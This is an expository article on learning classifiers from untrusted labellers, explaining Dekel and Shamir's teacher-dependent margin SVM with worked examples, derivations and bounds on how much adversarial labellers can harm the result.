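# Learning a Classifier from Untrusted Teachers: Margin-Based Methods That Limit the Influence of Adversarial Labellers

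## What is the problem, and how does a support vector machine use its labels?

Learning from untrusted teachers is the problem of training a classifier on labels from many sources when some of those sources are careless or hostile and nobody knows which. A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, and it usually learns from examples that somebody has already labelled with a category. Much of machine learning theory assumes that these examples all come from one fixed, honest process, but labels gathered over the internet mostly don't.

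*Good Learners for Evil Teachers* (Dekel and Shamir, 2009) gives the example of a search engine that improves its results by studying its own log. Each user is a teacher (any person, account or program that supplies labels), and each click is a label on a link. Most users click on what they find useful. But a search-engine optimiser, who makes a living by raising pages in the rankings, may work out that clicks matter, pose as many users and click on the pages he wants to promote. The second example is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anyone can pay strangers to do small tasks such as labelling images. Some workers build bots that seem to do the task but return worthless labels. A bot's owner only wants the fee, but his labels can do as much damage as deliberate sabotage.

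Two older remedies fit these cases badly. One relies on prior knowledge about the teachers, such as how the sources relate to one another. A search engine has no such knowledge of an anonymous account, and a hostile teacher will act against whatever the learner assumed. The other is repeated labelling, in which several teachers label each example and the learner compares their answers. Dekel and Shamir grant that this works well where it is possible. But the operator of a search engine cannot decide who clicks on what, and an employer who can decide who labels what gets fewer examples for the same budget, because 3,000 labels at three per example cover only 1,000 examples. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) notes that annotation is already slow and expensive. Judging teachers one at a time is also difficult because, as Dekel and Shamir point out in *Vox Populi*,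 many of them give only a handful of labels, too few to judge them reliably.

### The setting

Each example consists of an instance $x$, which is a list of numbers such as the word frequencies in a news article, and a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. An unknown distribution $D$ determines which instances occur and which labels belong to them. First, $m$ unlabelled instances are drawn independently from $D$ and split at random among $k$ teachers, with each instance going to only one teacher. Each teacher labels the instances they receive. The learner then receives all $m$ labelled examples and knows which teacher labelled each one. The learner's goal is to find a classifier that makes few mistakes on new examples from $D$.

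A good teacher labels examples according to $D$, including any ambiguity in $D$. An evil teacher may label in any way, and evil teachers may collude. Dekel and Shamir admit that this two-way split is crude, and they add that good teachers need not match $D$ perfectly, as long as a learner with only good teachers could find an accurate classifier. They require that most of the data come from good teachers and that the evil ones not know which examples the good ones hold. The first requirement concerns the share of labels rather than the number of teachers, so a spammer with hundreds of accounts doesn't violate it if those accounts together supply a minority of the labels.

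A key assumption is that the examples are dealt to the teachers at random. Their piles then differ only by chance, so if one teacher's labels fit the classifier much worse than everyone else's, the likely reason is his labelling and not a harder pile. Paid labelling can satisfy this assumption because the employer hands out the tasks. Search users choose their own queries and links, so the theory doesn't cover the search log, although it is the example that best motivates the work.

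### Where evil teachers sit among the kinds of label noise

The mildest kind of wrong label is symmetric label noise, where every label flips with the same probability $\eta$, below one half, whatever the example. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why it does limited harm in principle. A classifier with true error rate $R$ disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

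$$\eta + (1-2\eta)R.$$

With $\eta = 0.2$, two classifiers whose true error rates are 5% and 10% disagree with the noisy labels 23% and 26% of the time. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3, so the learner needs more examples to detect it, but the better classifier still disagrees with the labels less often.

Noise rates can also depend on the true class (class-conditional or asymmetric noise) or on the instance (instance-dependent noise). *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) considers both of these and symmetric noise, which it describes as less realistic. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses much the same division. Even its most general formula makes the probability of a wrong label depend only on the instance and its true label, not on who labelled it.

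Diochnos separately discusses labelling sources of uneven quality, where each source has its own pattern of errors and the errors are usually unintentional. In malicious classification noise, by contrast, chance determines which examples an adversary can alter, and he then gives them whatever labels he likes, perhaps taking into account everything that came before. If he also chooses the examples, within a fixed budget, Diochnos calls this poisoning rather than noise, so the click spammer who picks his own links is a poisoner. Evil teachers resemble the noise adversary because they are assigned their instances, and the poisoner because they hold a fixed share of the data.

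(The abbreviations are a trap. In the older convention, which *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* follows, "noisy not at random" covers any noise that depends on the features of the instance. Diochnos reserves it for adversaries.)

Evil teachers control labels but not instances, which greatly limits the harm they can do. If an adversary can replace whole examples, no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ once the adversary controls a fraction $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of them, which is less than 5% for a target error of 5%. This is a classic theorem of Michael Kearns and Ming Li, and Diochnos gives a new proof. The adversary only has to keep presenting one rare instance with the wrong label until its wrong labels are as common as its right ones. An adversary who controls only labels cannot do this. A learner that picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements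 can then tolerate any corruption rate below one half, given enough examples, a known upper bound on the rate, and some classifier in its repertoire that would be perfect on clean data. However, finding the classifier with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable. A support vector machine (SVM) minimises something easier, but this has drawbacks when labels are wrong.

### The support vector machine

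A linear SVM gives each instance $x$ a score, $\langle x, w\rangle = \sum_j w_j x_j$, where $w$ is a list of weights learned in training. It predicts $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. A full SVM also adds a constant to the score, which Dekel and Shamir leave out for simplicity. The margin of an example is its label times its score, $y\langle x,w\rangle$. The margin is positive when the prediction matches the label, and in that case it is larger when the score is further from zero.

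Training asks for a margin of at least 1, the required margin. The hinge loss is the amount by which an example falls short:

$$\max\{0,\ 1 - y\langle x,w\rangle\}.$$

A margin of 3 costs nothing, a margin of 0.4 costs 0.6, and a margin of $-2$ costs 3. The SVM is the $w$ that minimises

$$F(w) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max\{0,\ 1-y_i\langle x_i,w\rangle\}.$$

Without the first term, a learner could enlarge the margins of all correctly classified examples just by multiplying $w$ by a large number. An instance with a score of exactly 1 lies at distance $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary between the classes, so a short $w$ means a wide band around that boundary. The regularisation weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between low training loss and a wide band.

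To see how much each label contributes, rewrite the problem with a shortfall $\xi_i \ge 0$ for each example and the constraint $y_i\langle x_i,w\rangle \ge 1-\xi_i$. Attach a multiplier $\alpha_i \ge 0$ to that constraint and another, $\beta_i \ge 0$, to $\xi_i \ge 0$. At the optimum the derivatives vanish. The derivative in $w$ gives

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i y_i x_i,$$

and the derivative in $\xi_i$ gives $\alpha_i + \beta_i = 1/m$, so $\alpha_i$ cannot exceed $1/m$. Substituting both back leaves the dual problem, which has the same optimal value as the original one:

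$$\max_{\alpha}\ \sum_{i}\alpha_i - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j y_i y_j\langle x_i,x_j\rangle \quad\text{with } 0\le\alpha_i\le \frac1m .$$

The number $\alpha_i$ is the dual variable of example $i$, the weight with which its label enters the trained classifier. Dekel and Shamir mistakenly omit the factor $1/\lambda$ from their formula for $w$. Hastie, Rosset and colleagues derive this factor for a summed loss in *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine*, and *Mini-Batch Primal and Dual Methods for SVMs* (2013) gives the equivalent for an averaged loss. The omission rescales every score by the same positive factor, so it changes no prediction, but margins computed from the printed formula will be wrong.

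A multiplier can be positive only where its constraint holds with equality. Hence three cases:

| Margin of the example | Hinge loss | Dual variable |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 | 0 | 0 |
| exactly 1 | 0 | anywhere from 0 to $1/m$ |
| below 1 | 1 minus the margin | $1/m$, the maximum |

Examples with a positive dual variable are the support vectors, and the learner could delete all the others without changing the classifier. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, uses the term only for examples that lie exactly on the margin. That definition would exclude nearly all the wrongly labelled examples that matter below.

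### What a wrong label does

If the classifier contradicts a label, the margin is negative, so it is below 1 and the dual variable is at its maximum. For example, five teachers label two instances each, every instance is the single number $+1$ or $-1$, the true label is its sign, and $\lambda = 0.1$. Four teachers are good, and the fifth is evil and flips both his labels. The minimum of $F$ is at $w = 1$, which classifies everything correctly. The two flipped labels have margin $-1$, so each has a loss of 2 and the maximum dual variable, $1/m = 0.1$. The eight correct labels have margin exactly 1. Their dual variables add up to 0.3, because this sum minus the 0.2 from the flipped labels must equal $\lambda w = 0.1$. If they share it equally, each is 0.0375. The evil teacher's average is then twice the overall average of 0.05.

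If the classifier gives an instance a score of size $s$ on the opposite side from its label, the hinge loss is $1+s$, which grows without bound as $s$ increases. The label's dual variable is bounded, however, so a label with margin $-10$ influences the classifier as much as one with margin $0.9$ on an instance of equal norm. The SVM therefore never discounts a label, however strongly the rest of the data contradicts it.

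The length of an instance multiplies its label's pull, so a single wrong label on a long instance can have a large effect. If $\lambda$ is still $0.1$, and there are nine correct labels on instances at $+1$ or $-1$ and one wrong label on an instance at $10$, the minimum of $F$ moves to $w = -0.1$ and the classifier gets all nine correctly labelled instances wrong. The dual variables also reverse. The wrong label has reached margin 1 and has a dual variable of 0.091, while the nine correct labels are all at the maximum of 0.1.

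A high dual variable marks a label that the classifier disagrees with, which is evidence against the label only if the classifier is roughly right. Dekel and Shamir's motivating argument supposes that training has found a good classifier despite one evil teacher. Many of that teacher's examples will then have margins below 1, and the average of his dual variables will be unusually high. A good teacher's instances are a random sample from the same pool as everyone else's, so his average should be close to the overall average, apart from sampling variation. The learner can compute both averages without knowing any true labels, and Dekel and Shamir's method limits how far a teacher's average may exceed the overall one.

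## How does relaxing the required margin limit a bad teacher?

Write $S_t$ for the set of labels that teacher $t$ supplied and $|S_t|$ for their number. The influence cap is the constraint

$$\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}\alpha_i \ \le\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\alpha_i + \frac{\epsilon}{m\sqrt{|S_t|}}\qquad\text{for every teacher } t.$$

The left side is the teacher's average dual variable. The right side is the overall average plus slack, whose size depends on the slack parameter $\epsilon$, which the user chooses. Dekel and Shamir add these $k$ constraints to the SVM's dual problem and change nothing else. Their first algorithm, the teacher-dependent margin SVM, solves this enlarged problem.

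In the earlier example with five teachers and two labels each, the evil teacher's dual variables averaged 0.1 and the overall average was 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, his average is capped at $0.05 + 0.5/(10\sqrt2)$, or about 0.085, so the plain SVM's solution violates the cap and training has to find a different solution. With $\epsilon = 1$, the cap rises to about 0.121, which has no effect because no dual variable in that example can exceed 0.1.

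### Why the slack depends on a square root

The slack must allow for sampling variation in a good teacher's average dual variable. A plain SVM does not use information about which teacher supplied each label, so randomly reassigning the good teachers' labelled examples among them after training would not change any dual variable. A good teacher's dual variables are therefore a random sample from a fixed pool, the dual variables of all the good labels.

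When such a sample consists of $n$ values drawn without replacement from a finite pool of numbers between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that its mean exceeds the pool's mean by $u$ or more. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the bound as $e^{-2nu^2}$. Dual variables lie between 0 and $1/m$, so multiplying them by $m$ puts them in the required range. On that scale, the slack in the cap is $u = \epsilon/\sqrt n$, and the bound becomes $e^{-2\epsilon^2}$, which does not depend on $n$. Because of the square root, a given $\epsilon$ therefore yields the same bound for a teacher with five labels as for one with five thousand.

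The table shows the slack as a percentage of $1/m$, the largest value a dual variable can take. Its last row gives Hoeffding's bound on the chance that a good teacher's average exceeds the good labels' average by more than the slack.

| Labels from the teacher | $\epsilon = 0.5$ | $\epsilon = 1$ | $\epsilon = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 45% | 134% |
| 25 | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| 100 | 5% | 10% | 30% |
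| 2,500 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Bound on the chance | 61% | 14% | under 2 in 100 million |

A constant slack of, say, 10% would catch many good teachers with five labels each, but would let a teacher with thousands of labels exceed the average by far more than luck could explain.

A small $\epsilon$ limits evil teachers more tightly, but it also makes a good teacher more likely to hit the cap by chance. The chance that at least one good teacher does so grows with the number of good teachers. For 100 of them, Hoeffding's bound guarantees that the chance of any exceeding the slack is below 5% only if $\epsilon$ is at least $\sqrt{\ln(100/0.05)/2}$, or about 1.95. This figure covers the worst case, and a smaller slack can be enough when few good labels have large dual variables. If one good label in ten has the maximum dual variable and the rest have zero, the standard deviation of a teacher's average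 is $0.3/\sqrt n$ on the same scale. A slack of $\epsilon = 1$ is then 3.3 standard deviations, and a good teacher with many labels will hardly ever exceed it.

Dekel and Shamir used $\epsilon = 1$ in their experiments but $\epsilon = 3$ in the numerical example for their theory. In that example, 40 teachers give 25 labels each, for a total of 1,000, so the slack is 60% of the maximum value of a dual variable. The cap therefore cannot limit any teacher unless the overall average is below 40% of that maximum. When $\epsilon$ is at least $\sqrt{|S_t|}$, the slack alone reaches the maximum, so the cap never limits teacher $t$. With $\epsilon = 3$, this is true of every teacher with nine labels or fewer.

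The slack is a little larger than necessary for a teacher who holds a large part of the data, because the mean of a sample that makes up much of the pool cannot be as far from the pool's mean. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) gives a bound that accounts for this. Its exponent is larger by a factor of $1/(1-(n-1)/N)$, where $n$ is the size of the sample and $N$ is the size of the pool. For a teacher who holds five of fifteen good labels, a slack 14% smaller would give the same protection. With a hundred teachers who hold equal numbers of labels, the difference is negligible.

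### From the cap to the required margin

The cap is a constraint on dual variables, which are hard to picture. Turning the problem back into a search for $w$ shows what the cap does to each teacher's labels. The tool is again Lagrange multipliers, and *Lagrange Duality* describes the idea behind them as putting a price on each violation of a constraint. Give teacher $t$'s cap a price $\mu_t \ge 0$, and add to the dual objective that price times the room left under the cap:

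$$\sum_i\alpha_i - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big\|\sum_i\alpha_i y_i x_i\Big\|^2 + \sum_{t}\mu_t\Big(\frac1m\sum_i\alpha_i + \frac{\epsilon}{m\sqrt{|S_t|}} - \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}\alpha_i\Big).$$

The squared norm is the double sum from the plain SVM's dual in shorter form. Set $\nu_t = \mu_t/m$ and collect everything that multiplies a given $\alpha_i$. In the plain SVM that coefficient was 1. For a label from teacher $t$ it is now

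$$r_t = 1 - \frac{m\,\nu_t}{|S_t|} + \sum_{s=1}^k\nu_s .$$

The coefficient 1 in the plain dual was the required margin: it got there from the constraint $y_i\langle x_i,w\rangle \ge 1-\xi_i$. Nothing in that derivation depended on the number being 1, so the same steps in reverse, with $r_t$ in its place, give an SVM in which teacher $t$'s labels have the required margin $r_t$. The terms without any $\alpha_i$ remain as a penalty. Every choice of non-negative prices gives an upper bound on the optimum of the capped dual, and the lowest of these bounds equals it, so the learner minimises over the prices as well:

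$$\min_{w,\ \nu\ge 0}\ \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max\{0,\ r_{t(i)} - y_i\langle x_i,w\rangle\} + \sum_{t=1}^k\frac{\epsilon\,\nu_t}{\sqrt{|S_t|}},$$

where $t(i)$ is the teacher who supplied label $i$. If every $\nu_t$ is zero, every required margin is 1 and the penalty vanishes, which leaves the plain SVM. At the solution $\nu_t$ can be positive only for a teacher whose average has reached his limit. Somebody is always at or below the overall average, so as long as $\epsilon$ is positive at least one price is zero.

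The required margins, averaged over all $m$ labels, always come to exactly 1, because the sum of the prices enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The method therefore moves the requirement from some teachers to others and never lowers it for everybody. If a single suspect holds a quarter of the labels and has price $\nu$, his required margin falls by $3\nu$ and everyone else's rises by $\nu$. If he holds 1% of the labels, his falls by $99\nu$ for the same rise in the others. Relaxing the requirement for one small teacher among many thus costs the rest very little. (With several suspects the outcome depends on their relative prices. A teacher's required margin drops below 1 only if $\nu_t/|S_t|$ is larger than $\sum_s\nu_s/m$, so a mild suspect among severe ones can have a positive price and still face a requirement above 1.)

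Suppose $w$ stays fixed and $\nu_t$ rises slightly. Leaving aside labels that sit exactly at their required margin, the objective changes at the rate

$$\frac{\text{labels below their requirement, all teachers}}{m} \;-\; \frac{\text{labels below their requirement, teacher } t}{|S_t|} \;+\; \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{|S_t|}}.$$

Lowering a teacher's required margin helps as long as the share of that teacher's labels that fall short exceeds the share among all labels by more than the slack. The condition depends on how many labels fall short, not on how far they fall short.

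The rate is also why Dekel and Shamir expect the method to do best on data that are easy to classify. When the good teachers' labels have margins well above 1, few of them fall below a raised requirement, so the learner can relax a suspect teacher's requirement a lot with little added loss. The learner has less to gain when the good labels are crowded around the boundary, because a higher requirement creates new losses among them. Dekel and Shamir's bounds make this more precise.

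### An example with twenty labels

Four teachers give five labels each, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. There are two types of instance, a common one at $(1,0)$ and a rare one at $(0,1)$, and the true label is always $+1$. The score of every common instance is therefore $w_1$, and the score of every rare instance is $w_2$. Three good teachers together label 14 common instances and 1 rare one, all correctly. The evil teacher has 3 common and 2 rare instances and flips all five labels. If the twenty instances were dealt at random, he would get at least two of the three rare ones only about one time in seven.

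The plain SVM gives $w = (1, -0.5)$. On the common type, the 14 correct labels outweigh the 3 flipped ones. The rare type has two flipped labels and one correct label, all with the maximum dual variable of 0.05, so $w_2 = (0.05-0.10)/0.1 = -0.5$ and the classifier gets every rare instance wrong.

In the plain solution, the evil teacher's average dual variable is 0.05 and the overall average is 0.0275. Adding the slack of $0.5/(20\sqrt5)$, or about 0.011, to the overall average gives him a limit of about 0.039, which he exceeds. The good teachers stay within their limits, so only the evil teacher needs a positive multiplier $\nu$. His required margin becomes $1-3\nu$ and the good teachers' becomes $1+\nu$.

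At the new solution the good common labels sit exactly at their required margin, and so do the evil teacher's rare ones, which gives $w_1 = 1+\nu$ and $-w_2 = 1-3\nu$. Let $A$ be the total dual variable of the good common labels and $B$ that of the flipped rare ones. The other labels are all below their requirement, so their dual variables are at the maximum. Then

$$w_1 = \frac{A-0.15}{0.1},\qquad w_2 = \frac{0.05-B}{0.1},\qquad \frac{0.15+B}{5} = \frac{A+B+0.20}{20}+\frac{0.5}{20\sqrt5},$$

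where the last equation says that the evil teacher is exactly at his limit. Solving for $\nu$ gives $0.6 - 0.5/\sqrt5$, or about 0.376. The classifier is $w \approx (1.38,\ 0.13)$, and it gets both types right. The required margins are about 1.38 for the good teachers and $-0.13$ for the evil one.

| Labels | Number | Margin, plain SVM | Total dual variable, plain SVM | Margin, with cap | Total dual variable, with cap |
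|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, common | 14 | 1 | 0.250 | 1.38 | 0.288 |
| Good, rare | 1 | −0.5 | 0.050 | 0.13 | 0.050 |
| Evil, common | 3 | −1 | 0.150 | −1.38 | 0.150 |
| Evil, rare | 2 | 0.5 | 0.100 | −0.13 | 0.037 |

A negative required margin means that the classifier may contradict the evil teacher without penalty, as long as the score it gives the instance is no larger than 0.13. His two rare labels now meet the requirement and drop below the maximum weight, and their combined weight falls from 0.100 to 0.037. The one correct rare label, at 0.050, now outweighs them. His three common labels miss even the lower requirement and stay at the maximum. So the cap first reduces the weight of the labels that the classifier contradicts least, rather than shrinking all of a teacher's labels by the same factor, and here those labels happened to be the harmful ones.

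None of the good teachers' common labels originally had a margin above 1, so $w$ has to be longer to meet their higher requirement of 1.38. The longer $w$ raises the regularisation term from 0.063 to 0.096, and the penalty on $\nu$ adds 0.084. But the average hinge loss falls from 0.425 to 0.249, so the objective drops from 0.488 to 0.429. The capped dual has the same optimal value, which confirms the solution.

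The cap reduces the evil teacher's influence but doesn't remove it. His share of the total dual variable falls from about 45% to 36%, still more than his 25% share of the labels. A plain SVM trained with the same $\lambda$ on the fifteen good labels alone gives $(1,\ 0.67)$, so his remaining influence still pulls the rare score most of the way to zero. Dekel and Shamir's other method, teacher pruning, removes a suspect's labels completely.

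The result also depends heavily on $\epsilon$:

| $\epsilon$ | $w$ | Required margin, good teachers | Required margin, evil teacher | Evil teacher's share | Rare type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0.5) | 2 | −2 | 25% | right |
| 0.5 | (1.38, 0.13) | 1.38 | −0.13 | 36% | right |
| 1 | (1.03, −0.5) | 1.03 | 0.92 | 45% | wrong |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 1 | 45% | wrong |

The classifier gets the rare type right only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.6. At $\epsilon = 1$, the value used in the experiments, the cap has almost no effect, and at $\epsilon = 3$ it has none. With so few labels per teacher, a slack wide enough to protect good teachers from bad luck also protects an evil teacher who flips every label. At the same $\epsilon$, the slack is much narrower for teachers with hundreds of labels, so protecting good teachers conflicts less with limiting evil ones.

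Even with $\epsilon = 0$, the evil teacher keeps a quarter of the total influence. No teacher's average influence per label can then exceed the overall average, so all the averages must be equal and each teacher's share of the influence equals their share of the labels. The cap can never reduce a teacher's influence below that share.

### How to solve the problem

The objective is convex in $w$ and $\nu$ together because each hinge term is the larger of zero and an expression linear in both, and the regularisation term and the penalty are also convex. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum. In the dual, the cap adds $k$ linear constraints to a quadratic problem in $m$ variables, which any general quadratic programming solver can handle. Dekel and Shamir say only that several methods exist for either form of the problem, without prescribing one.

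With $w$ fixed, the regularisation term is constant and the rest is a linear program in $\nu$ and the shortfalls. With $\nu$ fixed, the problem is an SVM with unusual required margins. Alternating between the two would never increase the objective, but it might not reach the minimum. The lecture notes *Coordinate Descent* guarantee that only when the part of the objective with kinks splits into separate terms for each block of variables, and the hinge terms here have kinks that depend on $w$ and $\nu$ jointly.

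In the twenty-label example the alternation fails immediately. It starts from the plain SVM, with $w = (1,-0.5)$ and every price at zero. Raising the evil teacher's price by a small amount $\nu$ reduces the hinge loss on each of his five labels by $3\nu$, or $15\nu$ in all. But all fifteen good labels are at or below their required margin, so the loss on each rises by $\nu$, which cancels the reduction and leaves only the penalty. No other combination of prices does better. The linear program therefore returns zero prices, the SVM step returns the same $w$, and the procedure stops at 0.488. Reaching the minimum of 0.429 requires raising $w_1$ and $\nu$ together.

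Some fast SVM solvers have a similar problem in the dual. *Stochastic Dual Coordinate Ascent Methods for Regularized Loss Minimization* (2012) analyses a method that optimises one dual variable at a time. This suits an SVM without the added constant, because each dual variable is then restricted only to its own range. Under the influence cap, a label's dual variable may be unable to rise until other teachers' dual variables rise too, so updating one at a time can stall short of the optimum. Updating several variables at once avoids this, as does a subgradient method (gradient descent for functions with kinks) that updates $w$ and $\nu$ in the same step. Dekel and Shamir's second algorithm, the step-capped SVM, avoids the joint problem by training with stochastic gradient steps and shrinking any step that would break the cap.

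## What has been proved about the method?

Dekel and Shamir prove one theorem about how much evil teachers can harm a plain SVM, another about how much they can harm the teacher-dependent margin SVM, and a proposition about when the influence cap does not restrict good teachers. They give no theory for the step-capped SVM. The results are correct, though one proof has a gap that is easy to repair. The proposition and the second theorem are hard to use together, because the proposition needs a large slack parameter and the theorem is only useful with a small one.

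Let $S^g$ be the set of labelled examples from good teachers and $S^e$ the set from evil teachers, so that $|S^g| + |S^e| = m$. Let $R$ be the length of the longest possible instance.

### The yardstick

If the learner knew who was good, it could discard $S^e$ and train a plain SVM on $S^g$. Call the resulting classifier $w^\star$. Since $S^g$ is a random sample from $D$, $w^\star$ is about as good as an SVM can be with that many labels. Dekel and Shamir ask how far a classifier $\hat w$, trained on everything, falls short of it:

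$$\text{gap}(\hat w) = F(\hat w\,|\,S^g,\lambda') - F(w^\star\,|\,S^g,\lambda'),\qquad \lambda' = \frac{m}{|S^g|}\lambda .$$

Here $F(w\,|\,S^g,\lambda')$ is the usual SVM objective, with the hinge loss averaged over the good labels only. The gap is never negative, because $w^\star$ minimises that objective.

Dropping the evil labels raises the weight of each remaining label from $1/m$ to $1/|S^g|$. Raising $\lambda$ to $\lambda'$ in the same proportion keeps the balance between a good label and the regularisation term. Because most labels are good, $\lambda'$ is less than twice $\lambda$. In the example with twenty labels, $\lambda$ is 0.1, $\lambda'$ is 0.133, and $w^\star$ is $(1, 0.5)$.

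The untrained classifier $w = 0$ is a baseline for judging the size of a gap. It gives every instance a score of zero, so its hinge loss is 1 on every label. Its regularisation term is zero, so its objective is 1 and its gap is below 1. A bound of 1 or more on the gap therefore guarantees nothing beyond what this classifier achieves.

### How much evil teachers can harm a plain SVM

Theorem 1 states that if $\hat w$ is the plain SVM trained on all $m$ labels, then

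$$\text{gap}(\hat w)\ \le\ \frac{|S^e|}{|S^g|}\,\bigl(1+R\|w^\star\|\bigr).$$

The proof takes a few lines. Multiply the plain SVM's objective on all the data by $m/|S^g|$. The result equals $F(w\,|\,S^g,\lambda')$ plus the total hinge loss on the evil labels divided by $|S^g|$. That extra part is at least zero. It is also at most $\frac{|S^e|}{|S^g|}(1+R\|w\|)$, because no score can be larger than $R\|w\|$ and so no single hinge loss can exceed $1+R\|w\|$. Then

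$$F(\hat w\,|\,S^g,\lambda')\ \le\ \frac{m}{|S^g|}F(\hat w\,|\,S,\lambda)\ \le\ \frac{m}{|S^g|}F(w^\star\,|\,S,\lambda)\ \le\ F(w^\star\,|\,S^g,\lambda') + \frac{|S^e|}{|S^g|}(1+R\|w^\star\|).$$

The middle step uses the fact that $\hat w$ minimises the objective on all the data, so $w^\star$ cannot do better there.

The bound is fairly tight in the earlier example of nine correct labels on instances at $+1$ or $-1$ and one wrong label on an instance at 10. There $R = 10$ and $w^\star = 1$, so the bound is $11/9$, or 1.22. The plain SVM ends up at $w = -0.1$ with a gap of 1.05, so a bound that depends only on these quantities couldn't be much smaller. In the example with twenty labels, however, the bound is 0.71 and the true gap is 0.067, about a tenth of that. The bound is looser there because it has to cover the case in which every wrong label is on an instance of maximum length that points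 in the worst direction, and most data are very different.

### How much they can harm the capped SVM

Let $\hat w$ now be the classifier from the teacher-dependent margin SVM, and let $\hat\nu_t$ be the prices at its solution. Theorem 2 has a condition: for every good teacher $t$,

$$\hat\nu_t \le \frac{|S_t|}{m}\sum_s\hat\nu_s .$$

By the formula for the required margin, this means that training has not lowered any good teacher's required margin below 1. Under that condition,

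$$\text{gap}(\hat w)\ \le\ \frac{|S^e|}{|S^g|}\bigl(1+R\|w^\star\|\bigr)\left(\frac{\#V}{|S^g|} + \frac{\epsilon\, m}{|S^g|}\sum_{t\ \text{evil}}\frac{\sqrt{|S_t|}}{|S^e|}\right).$$

This is Theorem 1's bound times a factor, the sum in the large brackets. The low-margin term, $\#V/|S^g|$, is the share of good labels whose margin under $w^\star$ is at most

$$1+\frac{|S^e|}{|S^g|}\bigl(1+R\|w^\star\|\bigr).$$

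The slack term is the part that contains $\epsilon$. If all teachers hold equally many labels, it simplifies to $\frac{m}{|S^g|}\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{|S_t|}}$.

(Dekel and Shamir's prose describes $\#V/|S^g|$ as the share of good labels with a *high* margin under the learned classifier. Their formula counts low margins, and under $w^\star$. The formula is right, and it also fits their own explanation that the method works best when the good labels have wide margins.)

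The proof follows the same route as before, with the capped objective in place of $F$. That objective is already a minimum over all possible prices, so any particular choice of prices gives an upper bound on it. Dekel and Shamir set every good teacher's price to zero and an evil teacher's to

$$\nu_t = \frac{|S_t|}{|S^g|}\bigl(1+R\|w^\star\|\bigr).$$

These adjustments lower an evil teacher's required margin to $-R\|w^\star\|$. No label can have a margin below that, so the evil labels add no loss. In exchange, the required margin for good labels rises by $\frac{|S^e|}{|S^g|}(1+R\|w^\star\|)$. A good label with a margin above the new requirement still adds no loss, and any other good label adds at most the size of the rise. Summing these losses gives the low-margin term, and the penalty on the adjustments gives the slack term.

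The proof also needs the capped objective at $\hat w$ to be at least as large as $F(\hat w\,|\,S^g,\lambda')$, up to the usual rescaling, and this step uses the condition on good teachers. Dropping the evil labels and the penalty can only reduce the capped objective. If every good teacher still has a required margin of at least 1, the remaining losses are no smaller than ordinary hinge losses, and the inequality follows. If training has lowered a good teacher's required margin below 1, the capped objective may undercount that teacher's losses, and the argument fails.

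Neither proof uses the fact that the good labels are correct, so both theorems hold for any fixed set of labels and any division of the teachers into two groups. If a few good teachers happen to violate the condition, one can therefore count them as evil and apply Theorem 2 to the rest. This makes $|S^e|$ larger, and the remaining group is no longer quite a random sample from $D$.

A factor above 1 does no harm either, because the learner can always set every penalty to zero, which gives the plain SVM's objective. Theorem 1's bound therefore also covers the capped SVM under the same condition. The remaining question is how often the factor is below 1.

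The low-margin term can only be below 1 if some good labels clear the raised requirement. Since no margin under $w^\star$ exceeds $R\|w^\star\|$, this needs

$$R\|w^\star\| > \frac{m}{|S^g|-|S^e|}.$$

$R\|w^\star\|$ has to exceed 1.25 if 10% of the labels are evil, 2 if 25% are, and 5 if 40% are. In the example with twenty labels, 25% are evil and $R\|w^\star\|$ is only 1.12, so every good label counts towards $\#V$ and the factor is 1.30.

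Part of this difficulty comes from choosing prices that remove the evil labels' cost entirely. The same argument works with a fraction $c$ of those prices. A share $1-c$ of the evil labels' worst-case cost then remains, the margin required of the good teachers' labels rises by only $c$ times as much, and the factor becomes $1-c$ plus $c$ times the bracket, with $\#V$ counted at the lower requirement. If a quarter of the labels are evil, $R\|w^\star\|$ is 5 and most good margins are around 2, the full prices raise the required margin to 3 and nearly every good label falls short. At $c = 0.4$ the required margin is 1.8 and most good labels meet it.

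### When the cap leaves good teachers alone

Theorem 2 is of little use without some reason to believe its condition. Proposition 1 supplies one. Besides the random deal and the evil teachers' ignorance of the good teachers' examples, it assumes that the number of labels per teacher is fixed in advance and that $\epsilon > |S^e|\sqrt{|S_t|}/m$ for every good teacher. Then all good teachers have a price of exactly zero with probability at least

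$$1-\sum_{t\ \text{good}}\exp\left(-2|S_t|\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{|S_t|}}-\frac{|S^e|}{m}\right)^2\right).$$

Dekel and Shamir use the earlier example of 40 teachers with 25 labels each and $\epsilon = 3$, where the slack is 0.6 of the largest dual variable. A quarter of the teachers are evil, so $|S^e|/m$ is 0.25. Subtracting this from 0.6 gives 0.35, so the exponent is $-2\cdot25\cdot0.35^2 = -6.125$. Each good teacher therefore hits the cap with probability at most 0.0022, and the probability that any of the thirty does is at most 0.066. So none of them hits the cap with probability at least 0.934, which Dekel and Shamir report as greater than 0.93. The sharper inequality in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* would raise this bound to about 0.946.

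Since only a teacher who has reached the limit can have a positive price, it is enough to show that every good teacher's average dual variable is strictly below their limit. (Suitable prices always exist here. Farina (2025), in *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*, explains that linear constraints, like those in the SVM's dual, guarantee this.)

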